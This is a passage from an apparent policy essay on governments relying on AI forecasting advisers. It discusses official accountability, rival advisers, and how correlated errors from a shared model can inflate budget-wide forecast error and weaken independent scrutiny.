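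A named official should answer for each use of the adviser, following Macpherson's recommendation. Nobody can explain how a language model reached its figure, so the official may be blamed for a system they could not control. The duty is fair only if it covers what the official can control: whether the ministry tested the system for this use, recorded its forecasts and told the minister about its limits. The official also needs the authority to refuse. In the rail competition, the pressure to finish on time overrode warnings about quality. The OBR's option of announcing that it had too little time is a useful precedent, although it causes the government some embarrassment or a delay.

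A rival adviser would give ministers a second forecast, from another developer's model or from a human team. This would roughly double the cost of the advice, which may be a trivial increase for a model but a considerable one for a human team. Ministers could quote whichever forecast they liked. To prevent that, the ministry should publish both and decide beforehand whether to average them or follow the adviser with the better record.

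### When every department uses the same model

A rival adviser is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose adviser A's typical error is £1 billion and adviser B's is £1.2 billion, and neither forecasts too high or too low on average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the two forecasts reduces the typical error to £0.89 billion, so adding B helps even though B is less accurate. If the correlation is 0.9, the typical error of the average is £1.07 billion, and the ministry would do better with A alone. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so using a second developer's model does not guarantee different errors.

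Correlation matters even more across a whole government. Suppose ten departments each forecast the cost of a programme, and each forecast is typically off by £1 billion.

| Correlation between departments' errors | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | £3.2 billion |
| 0.5 | £7.4 billion |
| 1 | £10 billion |

When ten departments use separate forecasting methods, some guess too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels. If all ten use one model that underestimates how many people will claim a benefit, the treasury has to cover the full £10 billion shortfall. Each department's own forecast is no worse than before, so no department would notice the problem or have a reason to pay for a different model. The treasury or the budget office would have to look for it.

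Governments have made shared errors without AI, as with the take-up of American welfare and the effects of European austerity, but those errors came from several teams that happened to agree. A single commercial model could carry one mistake into health, pensions and transport forecasts at once, and an update by the developer could change all of them overnight. Sharing a model could also defeat the usual safeguard of independent scrutiny. If the tax authority used a model to write a costing and the OBR used the same model to scrutinise it, their agreement would give Parliament almost no evidence that the costing was right.

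A budget office could use the register to measure the problem, by checking whether departments' errors are correlated after accounting for economic conditions. This takes years of results, so the office also needs protection in the meantime. It could require departments to tell it which model they use, bar itself from relying on the most common one, and have human analysts forecast a random sample of policies before seeing the AI's answer. The last measure is the most expensive, but it also preserves the skills a department would need if the model failed or its developer withdrew it.

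Forcing departments to use different models would leave some with a less accurate one. For a small programme, the best available model may be the right choice even if every other department uses it. The case for variety is strongest where many forecasts are combined into one total, such as the national budget, and where a mistake would take years to reverse.
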